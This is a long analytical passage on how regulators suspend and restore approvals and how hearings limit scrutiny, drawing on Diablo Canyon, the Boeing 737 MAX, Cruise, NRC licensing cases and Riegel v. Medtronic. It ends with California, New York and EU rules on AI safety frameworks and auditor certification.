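Two statisticians who testified for the opponents, Peter Kempthorne of Harvard and Francisco Samaniego of the University of California, Davis, objected, as Ericksen did at Byron, that the sample was not random. The verifiers had favoured complex designs because they expected more errors there. George Apostolakis, an engineering professor who testified for the governor, explained that such a sample might be misleading because PG&E might have given those designs to its best engineers.

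Apostolakis also pointed out that if the sample was representative, the rest of the plant contained similar errors that nobody had found, and if it wasn't, the checks showed almost nothing about the rest.

PG&E's expert answered with Bayesian inference. He counted 3,968 design elements. The verifiers had checked 911 of them and found about 1.3 errors per hundred, and the project's staff judged that none of the errors threatened the plant or the public. The staff also told him that before the checks they had been 99.9 percent confident that no such error existed.

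If a single serious error is equally likely to be in any element, a check of 911 elements will miss it 77 percent of the time. The 0.1 percent doubt therefore falls only to 0.077 percent. To lower it further, the expert asked the staff for two more judgements. They thought any serious error had an 85 percent chance of being in the sample, because the sample covered the most important elements. They also thought the generally good quality of the work made a hidden serious error five times less likely. Together, these judgements lowered the final figure to 0.003 percent.

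Nearly all of this confidence came from the people whose project was in question. A sceptic who started with a 10 percent doubt would still have had about 8 percent after the purely statistical step. Accepting both of the staff's later judgements would have reduced the doubt to 0.3 percent, still a hundred times PG&E's figure. Apostolakis cited research showing that experts tend to underestimate risks, including a study by him and his colleagues that found parts of a nuclear plant failed substantially more often than experts had predicted.

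The appeal board ruled for PG&E in March 1984. According to PG&E's *Answer of Pacific Gas and Electric Company to Petitions for Review* (1984), the board held that reasonable assurance is a qualitative standard that cannot be converted into error rates. The board accepted that some errors no doubt remained, but noted that even the witnesses the opponents relied on thought serious ones extremely unlikely. PG&E also stressed that the NRC had ordered only sample calculations.

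The board's conclusion is well supported for earthquakes, because PG&E had reviewed the entire seismic design, but for the other systems it depends much more on engineering judgement. A random sample would have removed the risk of bias, but with 911 elements it would still miss eleven serious errors about 6 percent of the time. Only a complete recheck would have done much better, and Apostolakis questioned why nobody had done one.

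### Restoring the licence in stages

In December 1982 the NRC decided to restore permission in three steps: fuel loading and cold tests, then low power, then full power. Before each step, PG&E had to finish the work on the equipment needed for it. Before the first step, the NRC also wanted enough evidence from the whole programme to be confident that no other significant errors existed.

The Palladino testimony gave June 1983 as the planned date for the full-power decision. The verifiers issued their "final" report that month, on the date PG&E's project had requested, although much of the work was unfinished. The Center for Law in the Public Interest compiled a 24-page list of incomplete items from the NRC staff's own evaluation. Issuing the report unfinished on the requested date weakens it as evidence of the verifiers' independence, even though they openly stated its limits.

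On 8 November 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed PG&E to load fuel and run cold tests, according to PG&E's *Request to Perform Precriticality Hot System Testing*. Senator Alan Cranston complained to the NRC that it had acted before finishing its hearings on the design. A federal court later held that lifting the suspension did not require a hearing, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Deukmejian v. NRC*. Hot tests and low-power operation followed in 1984.

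The NRC authorised full power in August 1984, almost three years after the suspension. One of its inspectors, Isa Yin, still disagreed with how colleagues had resolved some questions about pipe supports. His concerns had led to seven conditions on the low-power licence. The commissioners gave more weight to a group of senior engineers and the advisory committee on reactor safety, both of which thought PG&E had done enough.

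About 500 of more than 1,400 allegations about the plant also remained formally unresolved. Letting them wait was reasonable because the NRC staff had screened every allegation for urgency, and those resolved so far had required fewer than ten physical changes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The error at Diablo Canyon was found before the reactor held any fuel. The Boeing 737 MAX had been carrying passengers for about 17 months when one crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

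The MAX's larger engines sat further forward than those on earlier 737s and could make the nose pitch up too easily in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The original version worked only at high speed and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser about four times as far on a signal from a single sensor. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

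The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's own employees. This saves time and uses the people who know the design best, but the FAA has to know which features to review itself. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and respond within seconds, so it rated the hazard as less than catastrophic. Some FAA specialists did not know how powerful MCAS had become. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's checks independently. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and prosecutors later brought a criminal case over what the company had told the agency.

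Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, including cutting electrical power to the stabiliser. On 3 December 2018, its engineers estimated that without a design change, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A House committee published the estimate a year later. The FAA let flights continue because it thought the instructions would reduce the risk enough while Boeing corrected the software, a job expected to take months.

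The estimate assumed a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each flies for 30 years, 15 crashes work out to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 300 aircraft were flying over the next four and a half months, for a total of roughly 110 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of another crash in that time would have been about 1 percent.

But the first crash had happened after only about 150 aircraft-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash that early was less than 2 percent, so the FAA had reason to suspect that the estimate was too low. The estimate also assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly, and the first crash had just cast doubt on similar assumptions about pilots.

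On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The crew cut power to the stabiliser, as the instructions advised, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move it by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA initially said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but did so on 13 March after satellite data and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities between the accidents. The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, normally acts only once per event and cannot overpower the pilot. The FAA also required simulator training and modifications to every MAX before it carried passengers again.

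In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems like MCAS and restricted the FAA's delegation of work on new, safety-critical features. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft and was issuing them itself. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of them again.

### Cruise's incomplete disclosure

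The suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, depended on how much it had told its regulator. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had meant to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection may have interrupted playback. Nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging.

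On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. It found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. The DMV set no end date and said it would restore the permits only when Cruise had met the department's requirements.

Cruise issued a software fix for 950 cars in November. The fix addressed the faulty manoeuvre but could not make Cruise's own reports more reliable, and the DMV depended on those reports to judge the rest of the company's driving. If the manoeuvre had been the only problem, the fix might have been enough, perhaps with temporary limits on the fleet. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, before the company had resumed driverless service.

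### Setting the rules in advance

A regulator can settle several of these disputes by writing rules for suspension into the original approval. It first has to define what triggers a suspension. Under the NRC's test at Diablo Canyon, the trigger is that the regulator would not have granted the approval if it had known then what it knows now. This works better for a new system than waiting for a certain number of accidents, because the first accident may already be a disaster. If the FAA had applied that test after the first MAX crash, it would probably have grounded the plane, because it would not have certified the version of MCAS on the plane that crashed.

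But this test would be too strict if it applied to every mistake, since any large project contains some. The approval should therefore list the assumptions that matter most, such as how quickly pilots will respond or who checks design data from contractors. If one fails, the holder should have to show why the approval should continue.

A strict trigger might also tempt companies to hide problems. PG&E reported its own error and lost its licence anyway. The rules should give some credit for prompt reporting, for example by letting a company keep its approval under tighter conditions when the danger is small. Concealment should lead to a wider suspension, because it casts doubt on everything else the company has reported.

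Once a listed assumption has failed, the holder should bear the burden of proof. In March 2019 the FAA in effect required proof that the two crashes were linked before it would act, while passengers bore the risk. Putting the burden on the holder will sometimes ground a safe aircraft, so the holder should get a quick hearing after the suspension takes effect. This would partly answer Roberts's objection without leaving the public at risk while lawyers prepare for the hearing.

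The rules should also state which activities may continue during a suspension. PG&E could keep analysing and rebuilding its plant, and Cruise could test with safety drivers, because neither activity depended on the finding that had failed. Regulators have fewer intermediate options with an airliner. The FAA tried one when it issued instructions to pilots, but these relied on the pilots to make up for a fault that Boeing had already underestimated.

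Evidence for restoring an approval has to cover the cause of the failure and anything else that cause could have affected. At Diablo Canyon, that meant correcting the drawing and checking other information that had passed between PG&E and its contractors. The NRC specified the kinds of checks but left the sample size to later plans, and nobody set an acceptable error rate. A regulator can avoid much of the resulting argument by deciding, before anyone knows the results, the minimum sample size, which findings would enlarge the sample, and how to choose the verifier.

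## How hearings and lawsuits limit which past failures are examined

People affected by a regulator's approval of faulty work often want a public inquiry into everything that went wrong. Hearings and lawsuits rarely provide one, because their rules restrict who may raise a question, when they may raise it, and what it may cover. Several nuclear cases from the early 1980s tested these limits, and similar limits apply to medical devices and aircraft.

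### Only admitted contentions

At the operating licence stage, a licensing board generally decides only the contentions it has admitted, and the NRC staff decide everything else. An appeal board explained this division in a November 1983 ruling on the Callaway plant. The agency's lawyer Cunningham (1983) sent the ruling to a senior colleague in *Appeal Board Decision in Callaway*.

Opponents therefore have to spot a problem early. At Diablo Canyon, the deadline for raising issues passed in spring 1974. In April 1977, local opponents asked to add construction quality as an issue. They explained that they had found no lawyer or expert on the subject until 1976, and that much of their information had appeared after the deadline. The licensing board refused because they were three years late. It held a short proceeding on construction that year, but the opponents could only cross-examine witnesses,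 not present evidence or demand documents. They declined to cross-examine on those terms.

Three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the refusal in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984), also known as *Deukmejian v. NRC*. They reasoned that deadlines would mean little if lack of money or expertise excused a party from meeting them.

Early deadlines are easier to defend for a design than for construction, because nobody in 1974 could have known how well a contractor would weld in 1983. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire was a more extreme case. In early 1984 its second reactor was only 22 percent complete, and the owners did not plan to load fuel until 1990, but the operating licence case for both reactors was already under way. A citizens' group objected that the case might end before the remaining work had been done and could be challenged. An appeal board declined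 to intervene, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's published decisions for March 1984. It acknowledged that the concern might be legitimate and noted that the group could ask the licensing board to keep the record open. The owners later cancelled the second reactor.

### Callaway and the plant as built

A contention about bad construction can fail even after it is admitted, because the board has to judge the finished plant. One dispute at Callaway was about steel plates set into concrete to support pipes, cables and structural steel. After workers had embedded 480 plates, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspector noticed some of the studs anchoring them had incomplete welds. According to a staff filing with the NRC, the company then tested the plates it had not yet installed, and only 0.08 percent of the machine-welded studs failed. The studs already in concrete could not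 be tested the same way.

The appeal board ruled for the company in September 1983. In a project of this size, it wrote, "there inevitably will be some construction defects tied to quality assurance lapses". The law requires only reasonable assurance that the finished plant "can and will be operated without endangering the public health and safety", not perfect construction. The board therefore considered whether the company had corrected the known errors and whether quality assurance had broken down badly enough to raise legitimate doubt about the plant as a whole.

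The second part of this test is essential because, if the board looked only at known defects, it would give an advantage to companies whose careless inspectors found fewer of them.

Nine days later, the opponents asked the appeal board to reconsider because of an NRC inspection report from April 1983. Inspectors had examined part of Callaway's design and listed 29 negative findings, 12 unresolved items and nine observations. Neither Union Electric nor the NRC staff had told the board about the report before it ruled. The company argued in its *Applicant's Response to Joint Intervenors' Petition for Reconsideration* (1983) that it would have been "surprising, if not suspect" for such a thorough inspection to find no shortcomings.

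The board refused to reopen the case. It pointed out that the report was about design, while the contention was about construction, and that the inspectors had found no pervasive breakdown. But the board was worried enough about one item to ask for more information. The engineering firm Bechtel had recalculated how the floors of one building would shake in an earthquake, using the building as constructed. Some results were well above the original design values, and Bechtel had not yet sent them to the engineers responsible for mechanical and electrical equipment.

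By November, Bechtel had completed about half of its review of the effects and found no deficiencies. That half included all the manually welded plates still in dispute, so the board left the rest to the NRC staff. This was a reasonable way to decide the contention, but it meant the board ruled before anyone knew whether the new figures affected other equipment.

Other questions about Callaway also stayed outside the hearing. Two days after the ruling, a licensing manager at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was still asking colleagues to evaluate two items from the same inspection (Youngblood, 1983, *Follow Up Actions for the Callaway Integrated Design Inspection*). On 2 October 1984, the NRC received a petition from the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group, containing 48 allegations about the plant's construction. The commissioners met two days later to discuss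 and possibly vote on the full-power licence (NRC, 1984, *Discussion/Possible Vote on Full Power Operating License for Callaway-1*), and the plant received it that month.

### Reopening a closed record

After a board closes the record, new evidence must meet a stricter test. It must be timely, concern a significant safety issue, and be capable of changing the result. NRC boards applied the last requirement inconsistently. The Callaway board asked whether the result "might" have been different, while the Diablo Canyon board, three weeks later, asked whether it "would" have been.

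The Diablo Canyon opponents first tried to reopen the record on design and construction in June 1982, after errors led the NRC to suspend the licence. PG&E and the NRC staff opposed this, but later conceded that the design evidence met the test for reopening. The appeal board reopened the design question in April 1983. In an order that August quoted by the Joint Intervenors (1983), the board wrote that the design errors had "seriously eroded" the confidence that a working quality programme normally provides.

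In July 1983, the NRC appeal board held a four-day hearing on whether to reopen the record on construction. California's governor supported the opponents. All sides could cross-examine witnesses, but the opponents could not demand documents. To reopen the record, they had to show either that uncorrected errors made the plant dangerous or that quality assurance had broken down badly enough to raise legitimate doubt about its safety. In December, the board explained why the evidence fell short.

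| Evidence | The appeal board's answer |
|---|---|
| The same senior managers and quality manual covered design and construction. | The two programmes had different histories, skills and methods, so failure in one did not imply failure in the other. |
| A former quality manager at a contractor, the H.P. Foley Company, described pressure to take shortcuts. He said the project manager had ordered people to remove red tags from faulty work. | Workers had already corrected the faults before anyone removed the tags, and the incident seemed isolated. |
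| Foley hired many welders and inspectors within about three months. Some people worked 60 to 70 hours a week, and inspectors missed bad welds. | The faults were minor. PG&E noticed them early and carried out ten audits. |
| An independent review of two of the twelve contractors found errors. | The errors were minor, and none required physical changes. |
| PG&E had promised to apply Appendix B to Unit 1 only as far as possible. | Construction began before Appendix B existed, so the promise was reasonable. |
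| A 1977 audit criticised Pullman Power Products, a piping contractor. | Pullman and PG&E had dealt with the problems, which did not amount to a systematic failure. |

Some of these answers are convincing. The opponents' main expert had never worked on construction quality at a nuclear site, and he largely inferred construction faults from the design faults. A senior NRC official also testified, based on 20 to 25 staff-years of inspection, that Diablo Canyon's record of violations was about average or slightly better. But the average for that period included several badly built plants.

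The review of two contractors provides little evidence about the other ten. If three of the twelve had had serious problems, a random choice of two would have missed all three 55 percent of the time. The reviewers chose these two because their work was extensive and vital to safety, which makes the result more useful but does not show how the others performed. The board replied that PG&E did not have to prove the quality of the remaining work at this stage. This was procedurally correct, but it means the refusal to reopen was not a finding that the work was sound.

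According to the opponents, PG&E had not disclosed the 1977 audit, although the licensing board was considering the quality programme at about that time. The opponents could not demand documents that year. The appeal board asked the NRC staff whether they were investigating, and Cunningham (1983), in *Diablo Canyon*, told the agency's technical directors that the question needed an answer. But the appeal board ruled without waiting for one. It should have waited, because if PG&E had withheld a critical audit, its other assurances about construction also deserved closer scrutiny.

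The opponents tried again in February 1984 with lengthy motions on design and construction. The appeal board told them to show why each construction allegation mattered. They conceded that few of the allegations were significant on their own but argued that together they revealed a pattern. The board denied the motions in June, except for one question about altered bolts that it settled later.

Many small faults can be evidence of a larger failure. A thousand unsigned inspection sheets, for example, suggest that nobody was inspecting. But a long list of faults doesn't prove this on its own, because a huge fifteen-year project will produce many even if people do good work. The opponents needed to show that the faults were unusually frequent or had a common cause, which is difficult without access to the company's records.

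### A hearing wrongly denied

On 31 December 1984, the D.C. Circuit ruled on the opponents' appeals and held that the NRC had amended Diablo Canyon's low-power licence each of the two times it extended the licence's term. The Atomic Energy Act entitles people whose interests are affected to a hearing when the NRC amends a licence, but the NRC had instead told the opponents to rely on their motions to reopen the record.

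The court accepted this for design, because the opponents had received a full hearing on it, but not for construction. The test for reopening a record is much stricter than the test for obtaining a hearing, so the chance to seek reopening could not replace the right to a hearing, and the NRC had broken the law.

But the D.C. Circuit gave the opponents no remedy. The low-power tests were over, and the evidence on construction had already fallen short of the standard for reopening the record. The court concluded that the same evidence would not have changed the outcome of a hearing, so sending the case back would be "an empty gesture".

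This reasoning is partly circular. The court held that the reopening test was no substitute for a hearing, then used its result to predict how a hearing would have ended. A full hearing could have covered more subjects and might have produced more documents. In the court's favour, the opponents had already cross-examined witnesses for four days, and their evidence had not held up well. The judges also thought that declaring the violation would discourage another. They warned that they would presume bad faith if the NRC repeated it, which might help opponents of a later plant but not the people living near Diablo Canyon.

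The court found a second error and again ordered no remedy. NRC rules let some reactor operators skip the usual tests only if they had "actual operating experience", but the agency had accepted simulator training instead. By the time the court ruled, the NRC had changed the rule to match its practice.

### Judge Wald's partial dissent

Judge Patricia Wald agreed with the court about construction but dissented because the NRC had refused to consider how an earthquake might complicate an emergency at Diablo Canyon, for example by blocking evacuation routes.

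The NRC's reasons were that an earthquake was unlikely to cause a release of radiation, that it was unlikely to coincide with an unrelated accident, and that the existing emergency plans were flexible enough to cope. But in a 1982 memo that the NRC later published, its own staff had advised that some planning for earthquakes might be appropriate at California sites.

The majority reasoned that a serious accident and a large earthquake were each improbable, so the probability of both at once was the product of two small numbers. This multiplication works only if an earthquake does not make an accident more likely, and whether it did depended on the seismic design that PG&E had just spent two years correcting.

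Wald accepted that the corrected design made an earthquake unlikely to cause an accident, but found little support for the NRC's other two reasons. The agency had not compared earthquakes with the other natural hazards that emergency plans had to cover, or considered whether an earthquake could do kinds of damage that a storm could not. She was baffled that the NRC treated earthquakes as important enough to redesign the plant but too unlikely for emergency planning. Emergency planning exists to prepare for unlikely events, so hers seems the better argument.

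Judge Wald also disagreed with the court's majority about the transcripts of the commissioners' closed meetings. Richard Ottinger, who chaired a House subcommittee, had read them and alleged that the commissioners knew they lacked enough evidence. Commissioner James Asselstine, who had voted against the licence, agreed. The majority refused to look at the transcripts because it considered the accusations too vague and feared that officials would stop speaking frankly. Wald wanted the judges to read them privately before deciding, which would have done little harm to frank discussion.

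Wald would have sent the earthquake question back to the NRC without stopping the plant, provided the agency acted quickly. The full court reheard the question and upheld the NRC in 1986.

### Three Mile Island and the need for a link

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged Unit 2, the NRC kept the undamaged Unit 1 shut and ordered a hearing on whether it could safely restart. The hearing could consider only issues with a "reasonable nexus" to the accident.

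The accident began when Unit 2 lost its normal water supply to the steam generators. A pressure relief valve then stuck open, and so much cooling water escaped that part of the core was uncovered. In 1983 the NRC staff raised a different concern about the same kind of valve. If a tube broke inside a steam generator, radioactive water could leak from the reactor's cooling system into the environment. Operators would need to lower the pressure quickly, and at Unit 1 they would probably use the relief valve, which did not meet the standards for safety equipment.

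The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group, argued that this issue belonged in the hearing. UCS had already named six functions of the valve that it thought required safety-grade equipment, and this was a seventh. It also said everyone had learned from the accident not to dismiss such equipment as unrelated to safety.

The commissioners excluded the issue in March 1984 because a broken steam generator tube had played no part in the accident. If every use of the valve counted, they wrote, the result could be "a never-ending proceeding". They also considered the staff's concern too preliminary to justify reopening the record, even if it had been within the hearing's scope. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky dissented because he thought the valve raised an important safety question that his colleagues should have answered instead of dismissing on "legalistic jurisdictional grounds".

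Some limit on the hearing was reasonable, since the NRC had already licensed Unit 1 and held the hearing only because of the accident. But the commissioners defined the link to the accident by its exact sequence of events, which left out a broader lesson about how the industry classified equipment. A broken tube was also a realistic concern at Unit 1, where the owner had found widespread corrosion in the steam generator tubes in 1981. The NRC dealt with the tube repairs in a separate case.

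### The Comanche Peak settlement

An inquiry can also end because the only party pressing for it settles, as happened at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. The Citizens Association for Sound Energy spent years challenging the plant's design and construction. In 1983 the licensing board found serious weaknesses in the plant's design quality assurance, and the owner later began a large programme of checks and repairs.

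In mid-1988 the citizens' group and the owner settled. The owner agreed to pay about $10 million, which covered the group's expenses and claims by former workers. The group's leader, Juanita Ellis, got a seat on the plant's safety review committee, and the group got access to the site. The licensing board dismissed the case in July without deciding whether the repairs had dealt with all the earlier failures. Another group, which had left the case in 1982, tried to return after the settlement, but the NRC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal.

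The group may have gained more influence from this deal than it would have from a hearing, since a seat on the committee let Ellis ask questions after the plant opened. The NRC staff also continued their review, and the first reactor received a licence in 1990. But the public lost the chance to see the remaining evidence tested and to read a ruling on it.

A separate, more troubling settlement restricted Joseph Macktal, a former Comanche Peak electrician, from voluntarily testifying about his safety concerns. In 1990 the NRC banned agreements that stop workers from bringing safety information to the agency, so workers can still report problems to it when a settlement ends the public hearing.

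### Device approvals and *Riegel v. Medtronic*

In some industries, approval can prevent injured people from suing. In 1996 a doctor trying to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond the pressure limit on its label. The balloon burst, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

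The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding review of medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held, eight to one, that this approval blocked the claims. A 1976 federal law stops states from adding safety requirements to those the FDA sets for such a device, and the Court treated a jury's verdict as a state requirement. Justice Scalia argued that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device has helped. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought Congress had passed the law to protect patients and had not meant to take away their right to sue.

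Patients can still sue if the manufacturer violated the FDA's own requirements. The Court had also allowed suits in 1996 over devices that the FDA cleared because they resembled older ones. That kind of review took the FDA about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for the kind the catheter went through. It makes some sense for a company to get more protection after a more thorough review.

The FDA reviews a device before most patients have used it, while lawsuits draw on what happens later. In 2009 a federal judge relied on *Riegel* to dismiss many claims over Medtronic's wires for implanted defibrillators, although the company had stopped selling the wires because some had fractured. The approval therefore limited patients' claims, even though the FDA had granted it when it had the least experience of the product. Lawmakers face a similar choice over whether passing an audit should protect an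 AI developer from lawsuits.

### The Boeing prosecution

In January 2021, US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government. They alleged that two Boeing technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, the software involved in both 737 MAX crashes. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms.

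The agreement described the misconduct as neither "pervasive across the organization" nor assisted by senior management. No court had tested this statement. Prosecutors tried only one person, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

In January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because it gave the court almost no role in overseeing an independent monitor.

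Prosecutors then made a new agreement in May 2025 that required no guilty plea. Boeing committed about $1.1 billion to a fine, compensation for families and safety improvements. O'Connor dismissed the case that November at the prosecutors' request. He thought the agreement failed to provide the accountability needed for public safety, but concluded that he had little power to block it. Some of the families asked an appeals court to reverse the dismissal.

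The civil cases were also narrow. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, and the families agreed not to seek punitive damages. Any trial would decide only how much compensation each family should receive. This spared the families from proving fault, but it also meant juries no longer needed to hear how Boeing had designed MCAS. Accident investigators and a House committee had already examined that question in public, so the public lost less than it would have if the courts had been the only place to learn what happened.

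### An issue the NRC could not exclude

The D.C. Circuit set one important limit on how far the NRC could narrow licensing hearings. The NRC required a successful emergency drill before a plant could run at full power, but in 1982 it adopted a rule that kept drill results out of the hearings. Drills usually take place shortly before a plant opens, and the agency wanted to avoid delaying licences.

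In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, decided earlier in 1984 than the Diablo Canyon case, the court struck down a rule that kept the results of emergency drills out of licensing hearings. It held that if the NRC treated a drill as material to its licensing decision, people entitled to a hearing had to be able to challenge the results. The ruling allowed such a challenge at the Shoreham plant on Long Island, where a licensing board found in 1988 that a drill had revealed fundamental flaws in the emergency plan.

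The Diablo Canyon case exposed a weakness in the ruling a few months later. The NRC must allow a hearing on an issue it takes seriously, but it can avoid one by deciding that the issue is not material, as it did with earthquakes and emergency planning. Courts can correct this only if they examine the agency's reasons for dismissing an issue, which is why Wald's demand for better evidence mattered.

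### Weighing the case for narrow hearings

The best argument for these limits is that a case has to end. The Diablo Canyon proceedings lasted fifteen years, and a determined opponent can always find another defect in a large plant. If each new defect reopened the case, no operator could rely on its licence, and the public would lose the electricity from safe plants as well as unsafe ones.

Expertise is a weaker justification for deference. Judges should be cautious about overruling engineers who have studied a question, but that is no reason to defer to an agency that excluded the question without studying it.

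Delay is a serious drawback, but an agency can often examine an issue without stopping everything else. Wald proposed this for the earthquake plans, and a regulator could also let a plant continue at low power while the regulator checks a contractor it has doubts about. A broader inquiry is most justified when the honesty of the records is in doubt, because the agency will have relied on those records for many other findings.

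Narrow rulings can also lead people to mistake an unexamined issue for a resolved one. The D.C. Circuit ended its 1984 opinion by calling Diablo Canyon "ready to begin generating electric power". The judges had reviewed only whether the NRC acted lawfully, and in the same opinion they found that it had wrongly denied a hearing on construction. Someone reading the last sentence could easily conclude that a court had found the construction sound.

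Regulators can reduce this confusion by stating in each decision which issues they examined, which they excluded and who remains responsible for them. The NRC did part of this at Kemmerer by stating in its order that the permit did not approve the design. The Callaway board left the rest of Bechtel's earthquake review to the NRC staff, but it usefully ordered them to give the opponents a copy of their final report.

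## Deciding who may certify an AI developer and what the certificate means

Under *Riegel*, FDA approval protects the makers of some medical devices from lawsuits. California legislators once planned a weaker form of this protection for AI developers whose models had passed a private certifier's checks. They dropped the plan before the state adopted two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

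### State laws on safety frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

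Nobody outside the company has to check the framework. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

SB 53 also sets no limit on risk. A developer that promises ten specific tests before each release breaks the law if it runs only nine, but it would be much harder to catch if it had promised only "appropriate testing". The law therefore gives developers some reason to keep their frameworks vague, although a vague framework may embarrass them once it is public.

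New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. A developer that releases a model every three months could still put out several between audits.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce any risks large enough to affect society as a whole, and report serious incidents.

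Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice agree to have independent outsiders evaluate a model. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched and found no qualified evaluator. If they found no evaluator, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

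The evaluators test the model but do not issue a certificate. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can have a model withdrawn from the market.

### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, one of the two California laws, covers anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law on AI. From 1 January 2029, anyone must register with the state's Government Operations Agency before offering, selling or conducting such an audit, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A firm that only tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon would probably not have to register, unless a state law required that test.

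According to the law firm summary published by Mondaq, an auditor has to supply its contact details, the laws it audits against, any professional certifications, a description of its services and its standard procedures. The auditor does not have to pass an examination. A customer can therefore learn from the registration who the auditor is and how it claims to work, but very little about how competent it is.

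The rules on conduct are stricter. An auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's scope and limitations, its results, how to correct any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on a client if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the client within the past 12 months.

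An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody has mentioned a job.

Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules because the state's accountancy board already supervises them. This makes sense for rules on independence and record-keeping, which accountants know well, but the board's supervision is not evidence that they can judge a test for dangerous AI abilities.

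### Independent verification organisations

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier. The Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have skilled staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess.

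A developer may pay an IVO at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's designation. It must consider misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence.

The state approves the IVO that issues the certificate, but the law explicitly does not make this approval an endorsement of any AI model. The IVO vouches for the developer's controls, and the developer decides whether those controls make a particular model safe enough to release.

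Governor Gavin Newsom brought some deadlines forward on 18 September 2026. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the agency must publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. It must set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, so registration will be optional for 13 months.

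### What an audit is worth in court

An early version of SB 813 offered developers much more. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person produced enough evidence to overcome that presumption.

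Under the final law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but calls the exact meaning unclear.

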